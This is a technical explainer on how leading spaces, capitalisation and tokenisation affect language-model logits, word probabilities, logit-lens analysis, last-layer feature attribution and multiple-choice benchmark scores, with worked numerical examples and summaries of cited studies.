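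In an invented model, the state after the final normalisation has three coordinates, which stand for the word "Paris", a leading space and a capital letter. A "Paris" feature in the last MLP contributes (2.5, 0, 0) to this state, and other components contribute 1.5 to the capital coordinate. In the middle of a sentence, a spacing feature contributes (0, 1.5, 0). After an opening quotation mark, a different spacing feature contributes (0, −1.5, 0).

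| Token | Row | Logit mid-sentence | Logit after a quotation mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | (2, 1, 1) | 8 | 5 |
| "Paris" | (2, −1, 1) | 5 | 8 |
| " paris" | (2, 1, −1) | 5 | 2 |
| " Rome" | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| "Rome" | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 3 |

The "Paris" feature adds 5 to the logit of each of the three forms of "Paris" and nothing to either form of "Rome". It puts Paris ahead of Rome in both contexts but doesn't affect whether the token starts with a space. Each spacing feature changes the gap between " Paris" and "Paris" by 3 logits and leaves the gap between " Paris" and " Rome" unchanged.

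A last-layer spacing feature can therefore change which token the model predicts without affecting the choice of city. Ablating it would change the top token from " Paris" to a tie between " Paris" and "Paris", and a researcher who tracked only the logit of " Paris" could mistake the feature for one about Paris.

Differences in token frequency can also separate the variants' logits. Suppose " Paris" is 20 times as common as "Paris" in the training text. A token frequency neuron that adds 0.1 times the natural logarithm of each token's frequency to its logit then raises the logit of " Paris" by 0.3 relative to that of "Paris", whatever the context.

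### How similar the variants are

Most published measurements are of the variants' input embeddings. *Mind the Gap* compared answer letters in Llama 3.1 and found a cosine similarity of about 0.6 between the same letter with and without a leading space. Two different letters had a similarity of about 0.3 if neither had a space and about 0.2 if only one did. This fits the additive picture, in which a shared letter makes tokens more similar and shared spacing does so to a smaller extent.

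Schäfer and colleagues found lower values in a 12-layer model they trained themselves, with average cosines of around 0.4 for pairs that differed in spacing, capitalisation or a plural "s". Both figures are high compared with those for ordinary pairs of tokens. *LLaCO* (2026) reports average cosines between 0.016 and 0.030 for the models it covers, and the average token's nearest neighbour had a cosine of 0.23 to 0.49.

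In models that use one matrix for input and output, these figures also describe the unembedding before the gain of the final normalisation rescales it. In other models, they are only indirect evidence about the unembedding. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that Pythia has separate input and output matrices, so the rows of its unembedding have to be measured separately. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector that promoted "To" was also close to the output row for " To", which hints that the two tokens have similar output rows.

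Schäfer and colleagues also tested whether a model needs separate tokens for the variants. They merged every pair that differed only in spacing and trained a new model on the merged vocabulary. For a fair comparison, they summed the original model's probabilities for each pair. Perplexity rose from 21.80 to 22.14. When they added a single learned vector to the input wherever a merged token had originally been the other variant, perplexity fell to 21.92, which was not significantly different from the original.

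So one shared vector captures much, though not all, of the information the model gets from spacing about the text so far. This again supports the additive picture. When the researchers merged spacing, case and plural variants, however, the model remained significantly worse than the original even with one such vector for each type of variant.

Merging also made the merged tokens slightly harder to predict. The researchers suggest this is because a single output row has to give high dot products in the contexts of both variants, which is difficult if those contexts differ. They can differ partly because the variants don't always mean the same thing. The token " he" is a pronoun, but "he" can also be the end of "breathe".

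### One word inside the model

The variants are different tokens at the input and output, but the model can treat them as one word in between. Schäfer and colleagues showed this by giving every token an exact duplicate and choosing between the two at random each time the token appeared in the training text. The input embeddings of the two copies reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on language-understanding tasks using only one copy of each token, and it scored just as well when they tested it with the other. Because the model had to learn that the copies were equivalent, it needed about 17% more training data to match one without duplicates.

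*From Tokens to Words* (2024) proposes that models have an "inner lexicon" for words split into several tokens. It suggests that attention moves information from a word's earlier tokens to its last one, where the MLPs retrieve a representation of the whole word. The paper couldn't recover 23% of multi-token words from the states at their last token, so such a lexicon would be incomplete.

Busigin and Pinter located the process more precisely in Llama 2 7B. They ran single-token words through the model both whole and artificially split, such as " poor" split into " po" and "or", and compared the two states in layer 30 of 32. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for " poor" but only 0.48 for " error", which was split into " err" and "or".

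To find the cause of the difference, they copied activations from successful splits into failed ones. When the two words shared their last piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap. When the words shared their first piece, the attention output was nearly identical in both, and copying it closed only 1%. Copying the output of that layer's MLP closed 53%. Attention thus brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Across twelve models, this happened in the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

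When the model fails to combine a word's tokens, the logits for the next token change considerably. After " ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "technology", as it does after the normal token " advanced". After " advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet". So a prompt that splits a word in an unusual way can give misleading logits even if the text looks normal.

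These experiments concern words the model reads. If the middle layers represent the next word in a similarly neutral form, later layers still have to add what distinguishes " Paris" from "Paris". The last layer could plausibly do some of this, but none of these studies tests it.

### How context selects the variant

The current token often contains all the information needed to select the right variant. The table gives typical cases for the word "Paris".

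| End of the prompt | Variant that fits |
|---|---|
| the tower is in the city of | " Paris" |
| the word on the ticket was " | "Paris" |
| the French capital ( | "Paris" |
| Answer: followed by a new line | "Paris" |
| # at the start of a lower-case hashtag | "paris" |
| in the city of, followed by a space | "Paris", but the prompt is unusual |

In GPT-2's tokeniser, a space also attaches to punctuation. An opening quotation mark in mid-sentence has a leading space in its token, while a closing one usually doesn't, so the model can easily determine whether the next word needs a space. Conventions in the surrounding text also matter. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* found that the form with a space is usually more likely, but that in expressions such as "a=b+c", the token "c" is more likely than " c" after the plus sign.

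A prompt that already ends in a space is harder. The next token should then be "Paris", because " Paris" would produce two spaces. But tokenisers normally join a space to the word after it, so the model has rarely seen a separate space token followed by a word.

*Mind the Gap* measured how this affects multiple-choice tests, which usually take the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. The study tested 15 models on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU benchmark. In one version, the prompt ended in "Answer:" and the answer options were letters with a leading space. In the other, the prompt ended in a separate space and the options were the bare letters. Every model scored higher in the first version, and the difference was statistically significant for all but two.

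| Model | Accuracy, prompt ends in a space | Accuracy, space belongs to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

The choice even changed which model ranked first. The largest difference across all benchmarks was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the choice mattered more than changing the order of the answer options.

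The bare letters did worse even though the list of options in the prompt also contains bare letters. Putting a space before each option in the list reduced the difference in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B but didn't remove it. Five worked examples in the same format as the final answer didn't remove it either. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the difference was no longer significant.

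The experiment's two versions compare different rows, but they also end in different tokens, so their final states differ too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the rows for " A" to " D" are better than the rows for "A" to "D". Separating the two effects would require applying both sets of rows to the same state.

### Four ways to read the wrong logit

Code that looks up a word's token can get the wrong one. GPT-2's tokeniser encodes "Paris" as the token without a leading space, which is wrong in mid-sentence. In the invented five-token model, this mistake would give a probability of 4.5% instead of 90.4%. Llama 2's tokeniser causes the opposite mistake. SentencePiece adds a space marker at the start, so the lookup returns the form with a space even if the prompt ends in a quotation mark and the next token shouldn't have one. Some tokenisers also add a start-of-text token, so code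 that takes the first token ID reads the logit of that token instead of the word's.

You can avoid this by tokenising the prompt together with the answer, taking the first token of the answer, and converting its ID back into text to check the spacing and capitals. If adding the answer changes how the tokeniser splits the end of the prompt, the comparison needs a correction. The mistake distorts some features' effects more than others. In the invented model, the "Paris" feature adds 5 to the logit of either variant, but the effect of the mid-sentence spacing feature changes from +1.5 to −1.5.

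A lens applied at an intermediate layer can split one word's probability between two tokens. Suppose the state there encodes the word "Paris" but not yet its spacing, so " Paris" and "Paris" each have a logit of 6.5. A newline token with a logit of 6.8 would rank first, although the two forms of "Paris" together are more likely. Once a later layer adds the spacing feature, " Paris" rises to 8 and ranks first. That layer then appears to have supplied the answer, although it added only the leading space.

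The solution is to add up the variants' probabilities at each layer. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) did this to compare languages in Llama 2 with the logit lens, and *RomanLens* (2025) did it for a word and its synonyms. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* instead used only the more likely variant's probability. With two variants, this understates the word's combined probability by at most half.

In the middle of a sentence, " Paris" leads " Rome" by 5 logits but leads "Rome" by 8, and the additional 3 come from the spacing feature. After a quotation mark, " Paris" leads "Rome" by only 2, because the spacing feature now lowers " Paris" relative to "Rome". Both answers in a comparison should therefore have the same spacing and capitalization, chosen to fit the prompt. If one answer is a single token only when it includes a leading space, as "llama" is in Llama 3, it is best to write a prompt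 in which both answers follow a space.

When a word is split into several tokens, scoring only the first can count support for other words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) mentions a model whose tokeniser splits "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian". The logit of "Libert" also supports any other word that begins with that token, so a feature that raises it need not be about libertarians. *Do Llamas Work in English?* counted every token that could begin the right word, such as "f", "fl" and "flow" for "flower", which can include probability that belongs to other words. To limit this, the researchers excluded translations that shared their first token with the English word, such as "photographier", which starts with "photo", like "photograph".

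Choosing single-token answers avoids the problem. If that isn't possible, the candidate answers should at least start with different tokens. The conclusion should then be about the first token only, because the probability of the whole word also depends on later tokens, which the model scores only at later positions.

### Pooling the variants

The model can choose only one token at a time, so the probability that it chooses any of several variants is the sum of their probabilities. In terms of logits, this sum corresponds to

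$$z_{\text{pooled}} = \log \sum_{v \in \text{variants}} e^{z_v}$$

a function known as log-sum-exp. If a single token had this logit, it would have the same probability as all the variants together. For variants with logits 8 and 5,

$$z_{\text{pooled}} = \log(e^8 + e^5) = 8 + \log(1 + e^{-3}) \approx 8.05$$

The weaker variant barely changes the pooled logit. If both variants had a logit of 8, the pooled logit would be 8.69, which is 8 plus the natural logarithm of 2. Pooling $n$ variants adds at most $\log n$ to the largest logit.

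Adding the logits would give 13, which implies odds almost 150 times those of " Paris" alone. The sum also isn't well defined. Raising every logit by 1 leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it raises the sum of two logits by 2, which would make the word seem more likely relative to its rivals. Averaging avoids this problem but gives 6.5, which is lower than the logit of " Paris" alone. Including a very unlikely variant would lower the average further, although another acceptable way of writing a word can't make the word less likely.

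In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared how eleven models answered yes-or-no questions. They wrote each of the labels "true" and "false" with three capitalizations and with no prefix, a leading space or a leading underscore, which gave nine variants per label. They pooled each label's variants with log-sum-exp and subtracted one result from the other. This also works for commercial models when only the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens are available, because a log-probability is a logit minus a number that is the same for every token and so cancels in the subtraction. If a model's list of likely tokens contained no variant of one label, they left that question out of the comparison.

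Pooling complicates direct logit attribution (DLA) because the logarithm of a sum isn't linear. With the normalisation scale fixed, the "Paris" feature in the invented model adds 5 to the pooled logit of " Paris" and "Paris", since it adds 5 to each. But the spacing feature adds 1.5 to one and subtracts 1.5 from the other. It changes the two logits from 6.5 each to 8 and 5, which raises the pooled logit by 0.86, from 7.19 to 8.05. The size of this increase depends on the other features' contributions to the two logits.

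Chlenski and colleagues avoided this in their layer-by-layer analysis by using a single token for each label, which keeps the difference between labels exactly linear. For a last-layer feature, one can attribute the logit of the token variant that fits the prompt, then compute the pooled probability with and without the feature.

Pooling the probabilities of a word's variants in the model's final output makes sense only if every variant gives acceptable text. After "Answer:", " Paris", "Paris" and "PARIS" are all reasonable. After "in the city of", the token "Paris" produces "ofParis", so its 4.5% in the invented model is the probability of a typing error and should be left out of the total. Capitals can also change the word itself, as with "Polish" and "polish". The rule can be looser for a logit lens at an intermediate layer, where the aim is to see whether the state favours a word at all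 and the spacing may not be determined yet.

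## From token logits to the probability of a word

If the model gives the token " Paris" a probability of 70%, the probability of the word "Paris" can be lower, because the next token could be "ian", which would make the word "Parisian". The word ends only if the next token begins with a space or a punctuation mark, or is the end-of-text marker. The difference between the two probabilities is small after "in the city of", where few longer words would fit, but for some other words they differ by a large factor.

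### Word probabilities that add up to more than 1

Researchers usually calculate the probability of a word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Oh and Schuler (2024, *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*) prove that these word probabilities may not form a valid probability distribution. They divide the vocabulary into $V_B$, the tokens that begin with a space, and $V_I$, the tokens that don't. A word is one token from $V_B$ followed by zero or more tokens from $V_I$.

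Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to $j_1$, from $V_B$, as the next token, and probability 1 to $j_2$, from $V_I$, as the token after it. The product of the token probabilities is then 1 for the one-token word $j_1$ and $1 \times 1 = 1$ for the two-token word $j_1 j_2$. Only one of these words can come next, yet their probabilities add up to 2.

Real cases are less extreme. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so "mat" and "matron" share their first token after "I was a". The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that only three words are possible.

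| Word | Product of token probabilities | Probability that the word then ends | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| matron | 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 1 | 0.19 |
| nurse | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Total | 1.19 | | 1.00 |

The product of the token probabilities makes "mat" slightly more likely than "matron", although people rarely say "I was a mat". It can never make "matron" more likely than "mat", because multiplying the probability of " mat" by another probability can't make it larger.

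If a new word is certain to begin, the total is the average number of tokens in that word. This is because the products for all one-token sequences add up to 1, those for all two-token sequences add up to the probability that the word has at least two tokens, and so on. Here the average is $0.81 \times 1 + 0.19 \times 2 = 1.19$. Altıntaş and colleagues measured an average of 1.30 tokens per English word for GPT-2's tokeniser, so totals of around 1.3 are probably typical.

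### Moving the space to the word it follows

The product for "mat" includes the space before the word, because that space is part of the token " mat", but it leaves out the space after it. Oh and Schuler's correction does the reverse. Let $B(c)$ be the probability that the next token after the context $c$ begins with a space. Then

$$P(w \mid c) = P(\text{tokens of } w \mid c)\;\frac{B(c,w)}{B(c)}$$

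where $(c,w)$ is the context with the word added. The numerator requires the new word to end. The denominator removes the requirement that the previous word ended, which now counts towards the probability of that word. In the example, $B(c)$ is 1 and $B(c,w)$ is 0.05 for "mat", which gives 0.01.

Before the division, the corrected products for all words add up to the probability that a new word begins and eventually ends. If every word eventually ends, this probability is $B(c)$, so the products add up to 1 after the division.

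The correction needs no retraining. At the end of each word, it only adds up the probabilities of all tokens in $V_B$, which the model has already computed. Over a whole text, almost all the factors cancel, because each $B$ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The correction therefore barely changes the probability of the text, but it can greatly change how that probability is divided among the words.

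The correction affects surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of a word's probability. In "I was a mat in France", the unlikely event is that the word ends after "mat" instead of continuing with "ron". All tokens that begin with a space have a total probability of 0.05 there, so without the correction "in" gets a surprisal of at least 3 nats, even if no other word could follow. The correction moves those 3 nats to "mat".

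Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the same correction at about the same time. They show that whether it is needed depends on which end of a word the tokeniser marks. If the tokeniser marks the end, the last token of a word shows that the word is complete, and the plain product is correct. GPT, Pythia and Mistral models use tokenisers that mark the beginning, so the plain product for "mark" also includes the probability of "marker", "marking" and "marked" whenever these start with the token " mark".

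Tokenisers that mark the beginnings of words typically leave the mark off the first word of a text, so the denominator for that word has to cover the tokens without a leading space. Some tokenisers that mark the ends of words leave the mark off before punctuation, and these also need a correction.

The result also depends on what counts as a word. Oh and Schuler separate words only at spaces, so "Paris." and "Paris" are different words. Pimentel and Meister's method also works if words are separated by punctuation and endings such as "'s", and tokens that begin with these then count as boundaries too. This definition suits the Eiffel prompt better because the answer could easily be the last word of its sentence.

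Pimentel and Meister also discuss a method by Giulianelli and colleagues (2024) that gives the probability of any span of characters. It doesn't replace the correction, because no single span is equivalent to a word. The span "Paris" also matches the beginning of "Parisian", and "Paris" followed by a space leaves out "Paris" followed by a comma. But one can get the word's probability by adding up the probabilities of "Paris" followed by each character that could end the word.

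### Effects on predicted reading times

Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how long people take to read each word. In many experiments, readers press a key to reveal one word at a time. Someone who sees "mat" already knows that the word has ended, so the corrected surprisal better matches what the reader knows.

Oh and Schuler tested the correction on garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation that a later word rules out. In one of these, "the room" seems to be the object of "left" until "turned" shows that it starts a new clause. The control version prevents this misreading with a comma after "left". They used 995,814 reading times from other sentences to convert GPT-2's surprisals into milliseconds, then predicted the slowdown for 24 garden-path items.

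The correction reduced the predicted slowdown on both words after "turned", and the reduction was significant in every comparison except one for GPT-2 Large. GPT-2 gives a comma a high probability after "room", so part of the surprisal of "turned" had come from the space in front of it. Earlier studies had found that language models predict too little slowdown on such sentences, and the correction makes the shortfall larger.

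The results for ordinary text conflict. In Oh and Schuler's tests with Pythia models, corrected surprisal predicted reading times less well on two collections of texts, Natural Stories and Dundee. The drop was largest for models early in training. Pimentel and Meister used four collections, including the same two, and found small improvements, which were significant for only a few individual models but consistent across all models taken together. Oh and Schuler suspect the results differ because the two teams' statistical models control for different properties of the words. The case for the correction therefore rests on the proof, not on whether corrected values fit human behaviour better.

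### Prompts that end in the wrong place

A related problem arises when a prompt ends partway through a word. Suppose a prompt ends in "the city of Par", and the tokeniser turns the last piece into " Par". In the training text, "Paris" after a space was practically always the single token " Paris", so " Par" was almost never followed by "is". The token " Par" is therefore evidence that the word is not "Paris", and adding the start of the right answer to the prompt can make the model less likely to complete it.

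Pimentel and Meister use the term "unmapped" for token sequences that the tokeniser never produces. A perfect model of tokenised text would give these sequences a probability of zero. A real model can't, because the softmax gives every token some probability. The model has also had little or no training on what follows such a sequence.

A separate space at the end of a prompt causes the same difficulty. In Llama 3.1, it probably also shifts some probability from words to digits, which normally follow a separate space.

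This can affect published results. *Mind the Gap* found higher accuracy in its multiple-choice experiments when the space was part of the answer letter's token, but studies differ in which version they use, and the evaluation library Lighteval isn't consistent across its own datasets. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 72B, the two models that swapped first place on MMLU, were never more than 0.7 points apart, but gaps of this size are common between models on leaderboards.

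Joining the space to the letter also made most models' confidence more accurate. The calibration error fell for 12 of the 15 models, for example from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B, though it rose from 3.9 to 4.9 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Joining them also raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on translated questions, by between 2.3 points in German and 4.3 in Chinese. It made no difference when the options were numbered instead of lettered, because the tokens were then the same either way.

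The study normalized the probabilities over the four answer letters only. If a separate space had made all four letters less likely by the same factor, accuracy and calibration would not have changed. The separate space must therefore have changed the differences between the letters' logits. A badly placed space can thus distort a test of a last-layer feature, even when the test compares two well-matched answers.

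### Token healing and exact conversion

Token healing repairs the end of the prompt before the model continues it. It removes the last token and lets the model choose again, but only among tokens that agree with the removed text. For "the city of Par", the model goes back to "the city of" and can choose " Paris", " Parma" or " Par". (It can also choose a shorter piece such as " Pa", as long as the following token completes the removed text.)

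Token healing sometimes has to remove more than one token. Suppose a tokeniser has a single token for " Parisian" but splits " Parisi" into " Paris" and "i". If token healing removes only the "i", the prompt still ends in " Paris", and the model can produce "Parisian" only through the unusual sequence " Paris", "ian".

Exact conversion avoids this by adding up every way in which tokens could produce the text. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that turns a token-based model into a statistically equivalent byte-level model without retraining. (A byte is one character in plain English text.) The principle is easiest to see for the next character after a short piece of text:

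1. Keep the prompt's tokens up to the last place where the tokeniser always cuts, such as the space before the unfinished word.
2. List the token sequences that could follow and whose text begins with the unfinished piece. Stop each sequence at the token that reaches or passes the end of the piece.
3. Multiply the token probabilities within each sequence and add up the products. This gives the probability of the unfinished piece.
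4. Do the same for the piece with one more character added, and divide by the result of step 3.

For example, suppose that after "the city of" the model gives " Paris" a probability of 0.70, " Parma" 0.05 and " Par" 0.01, and that no other sequence produces " Par". The piece " Par" has a probability of 0.76. If the token after " Par" begins with "i" 20% of the time, the piece " Pari" has a probability of $0.70 + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.702$. The probability that the next character after " Par" is "i" is therefore $0.702/0.76$, or 92%. Someone who gave the model the token " Par" and read its next prediction would get 20%.

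Step 2 takes the most computation. A string of $n$ characters has up to $2^{n-1}$ possible splits, and each split included in the calculation needs its own model predictions. Leaving out splits that the tokeniser would never produce removes most of them, but ignores the small probability that a real model assigns to such splits. When Altıntaş and colleagues ran the public implementation of Phan and colleagues' method, 40 questions took several hours instead of a few minutes. The implementation also relied heavily on SentencePiece, which only three of Altıntaş and colleagues' 14 tokenisers use.

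### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokeniser

Altıntaş and colleagues trained those 14 models to isolate the effect of the tokeniser. Each had about one billion parameters, not counting its token vectors, and all shared an architecture, starting weights, data and number of training tokens. The researchers tested the models on easy questions such as "The capital of France is", then altered the questions and measured what share of its original accuracy each model lost. The table gives these losses, in percent, for English questions with two alterations that affect spacing.

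| Tokeniser | Accuracy on original questions | Share lost when spaces were removed | Share lost when the text was spaced out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 88 | 13 | 66 |
| Tekken | 95 | 12 | 63 |
| GPT-2 | 95 | 16 | 63 |
| Llama 3.2 | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| ByT5 (one token per byte) | 90 | 18 | 69 |
| mBERT | 93 | 24 | 59 |
| Average of all 14 | 95 | 17 | 64 |

When spaces were missing, the mBERT model lost twice as large a share of its accuracy as the Tekken model. But spaced-out text greatly reduced every model's accuracy, including that of the model that reads single bytes, so broken-up tokens can't be the only cause. Such text is probably just rare in training data.

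TokenMonster is the tokeniser most relevant to the problem of token variants, because it treats "hello" with and without a leading space as the same token. Over all the kinds of alteration in the benchmark, the TokenMonster model lost the smallest share of its accuracy, 17% compared with an average of 24%. Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that this consistency is the reason, but they didn't test the idea separately, and Tekken did slightly better on missing spaces. The TokenMonster model also had the lowest accuracy before the alterations, 76% over all languages and subjects compared with an average of 84%. Multiplying these averages suggests that it answered roughly 63% of the altered questions correctly, close to the average model's 64%.

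For the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser, exact conversion reduced the average loss from 26% to 17%, but accuracy on the original questions fell from 86% to 65%. By the same calculation, accuracy on the altered questions must have fallen from roughly 64% to 54%. Altıntaş and colleagues don't explain the drop. One possible reason is again the problem of word endings, since the byte-level probability of an answer such as "gold" also includes the probability of "golden".

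One of the paper's examples doesn't support its conclusion that trivial differences in whitespace can be catastrophic. All 14 models answered a question about the unit "m^3" correctly in plain text. Eight did so when it was formatted in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and two when the exponent was also in braces. The number was still two when spaces were added inside the braces, so the drop from eight to two came from the braces.

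### What a last-layer feature can change

For a word that consists of one token, such as "Paris", the corrected formula becomes

$$P(\text{Paris} \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Paris}}}}{\sum_{u \in V_B} e^{z_u}} \; B(c, \text{Paris})$$

where $z_{\text{Paris}}$ is the logit of " Paris". Dividing by $B(c)$ has turned the ordinary softmax into one that covers only the tokens that can begin a word.

A feature in the last MLP that is active at "of" can change only the fraction, because the model computes $B(c, \text{Paris})$ at the next position, which the feature can't affect. To find the feature's effect on the word's probability, one can therefore calculate $B(c, \text{Paris})$ once, by running the model on the prompt with " Paris" added, and compare the fraction with and without the feature.

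Some features raise the probability of the token without raising that of the word. In the invented five-token model with three spellings of "Paris", the mid-sentence spacing feature raises the probability of " Paris" from 48% to 90%. The feature makes a new word more likely to begin but doesn't affect which word it is, because it adds the same amount to the logit of every token with a leading space. The fraction therefore stays at 95%.

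A feature can also support a different word from the one its top token suggests. Suppose a last-MLP feature at "a" in "I was a" doubles the probability of " mat" from 0.10 to 0.20. Multiplying its direction by the unembedding would show " mat" at the top, and a researcher might call it a "mat" feature. With the word endings from the earlier table, the feature raises the probability of "mat" from 0.005 to 0.01 and that of "matron" from 0.095 to 0.19, so nearly all of the added probability goes to "matron". No last-layer feature at "a" can change the ratio between the two words, because they share their first token and the model separates them only at the next position.

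A feature at the position of " mat" itself can do so without promoting either word. If it adds 1 to the logits of all tokens that begin with a space, the probability that the word ends rises from 5% to 12.5%, and the probability of "mat" rises from 0.01 to 0.025. The list of tokens it promotes would contain thousands of unrelated words and would not show that the feature makes "mat" more likely.

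These limits hold only if the experimenter changes the feature at a single position. Ablating it at every position can change both the first token and the word's ending. Changing a feature in an earlier layer can also affect both, even at a single position, because attention can carry the effects to the next position.
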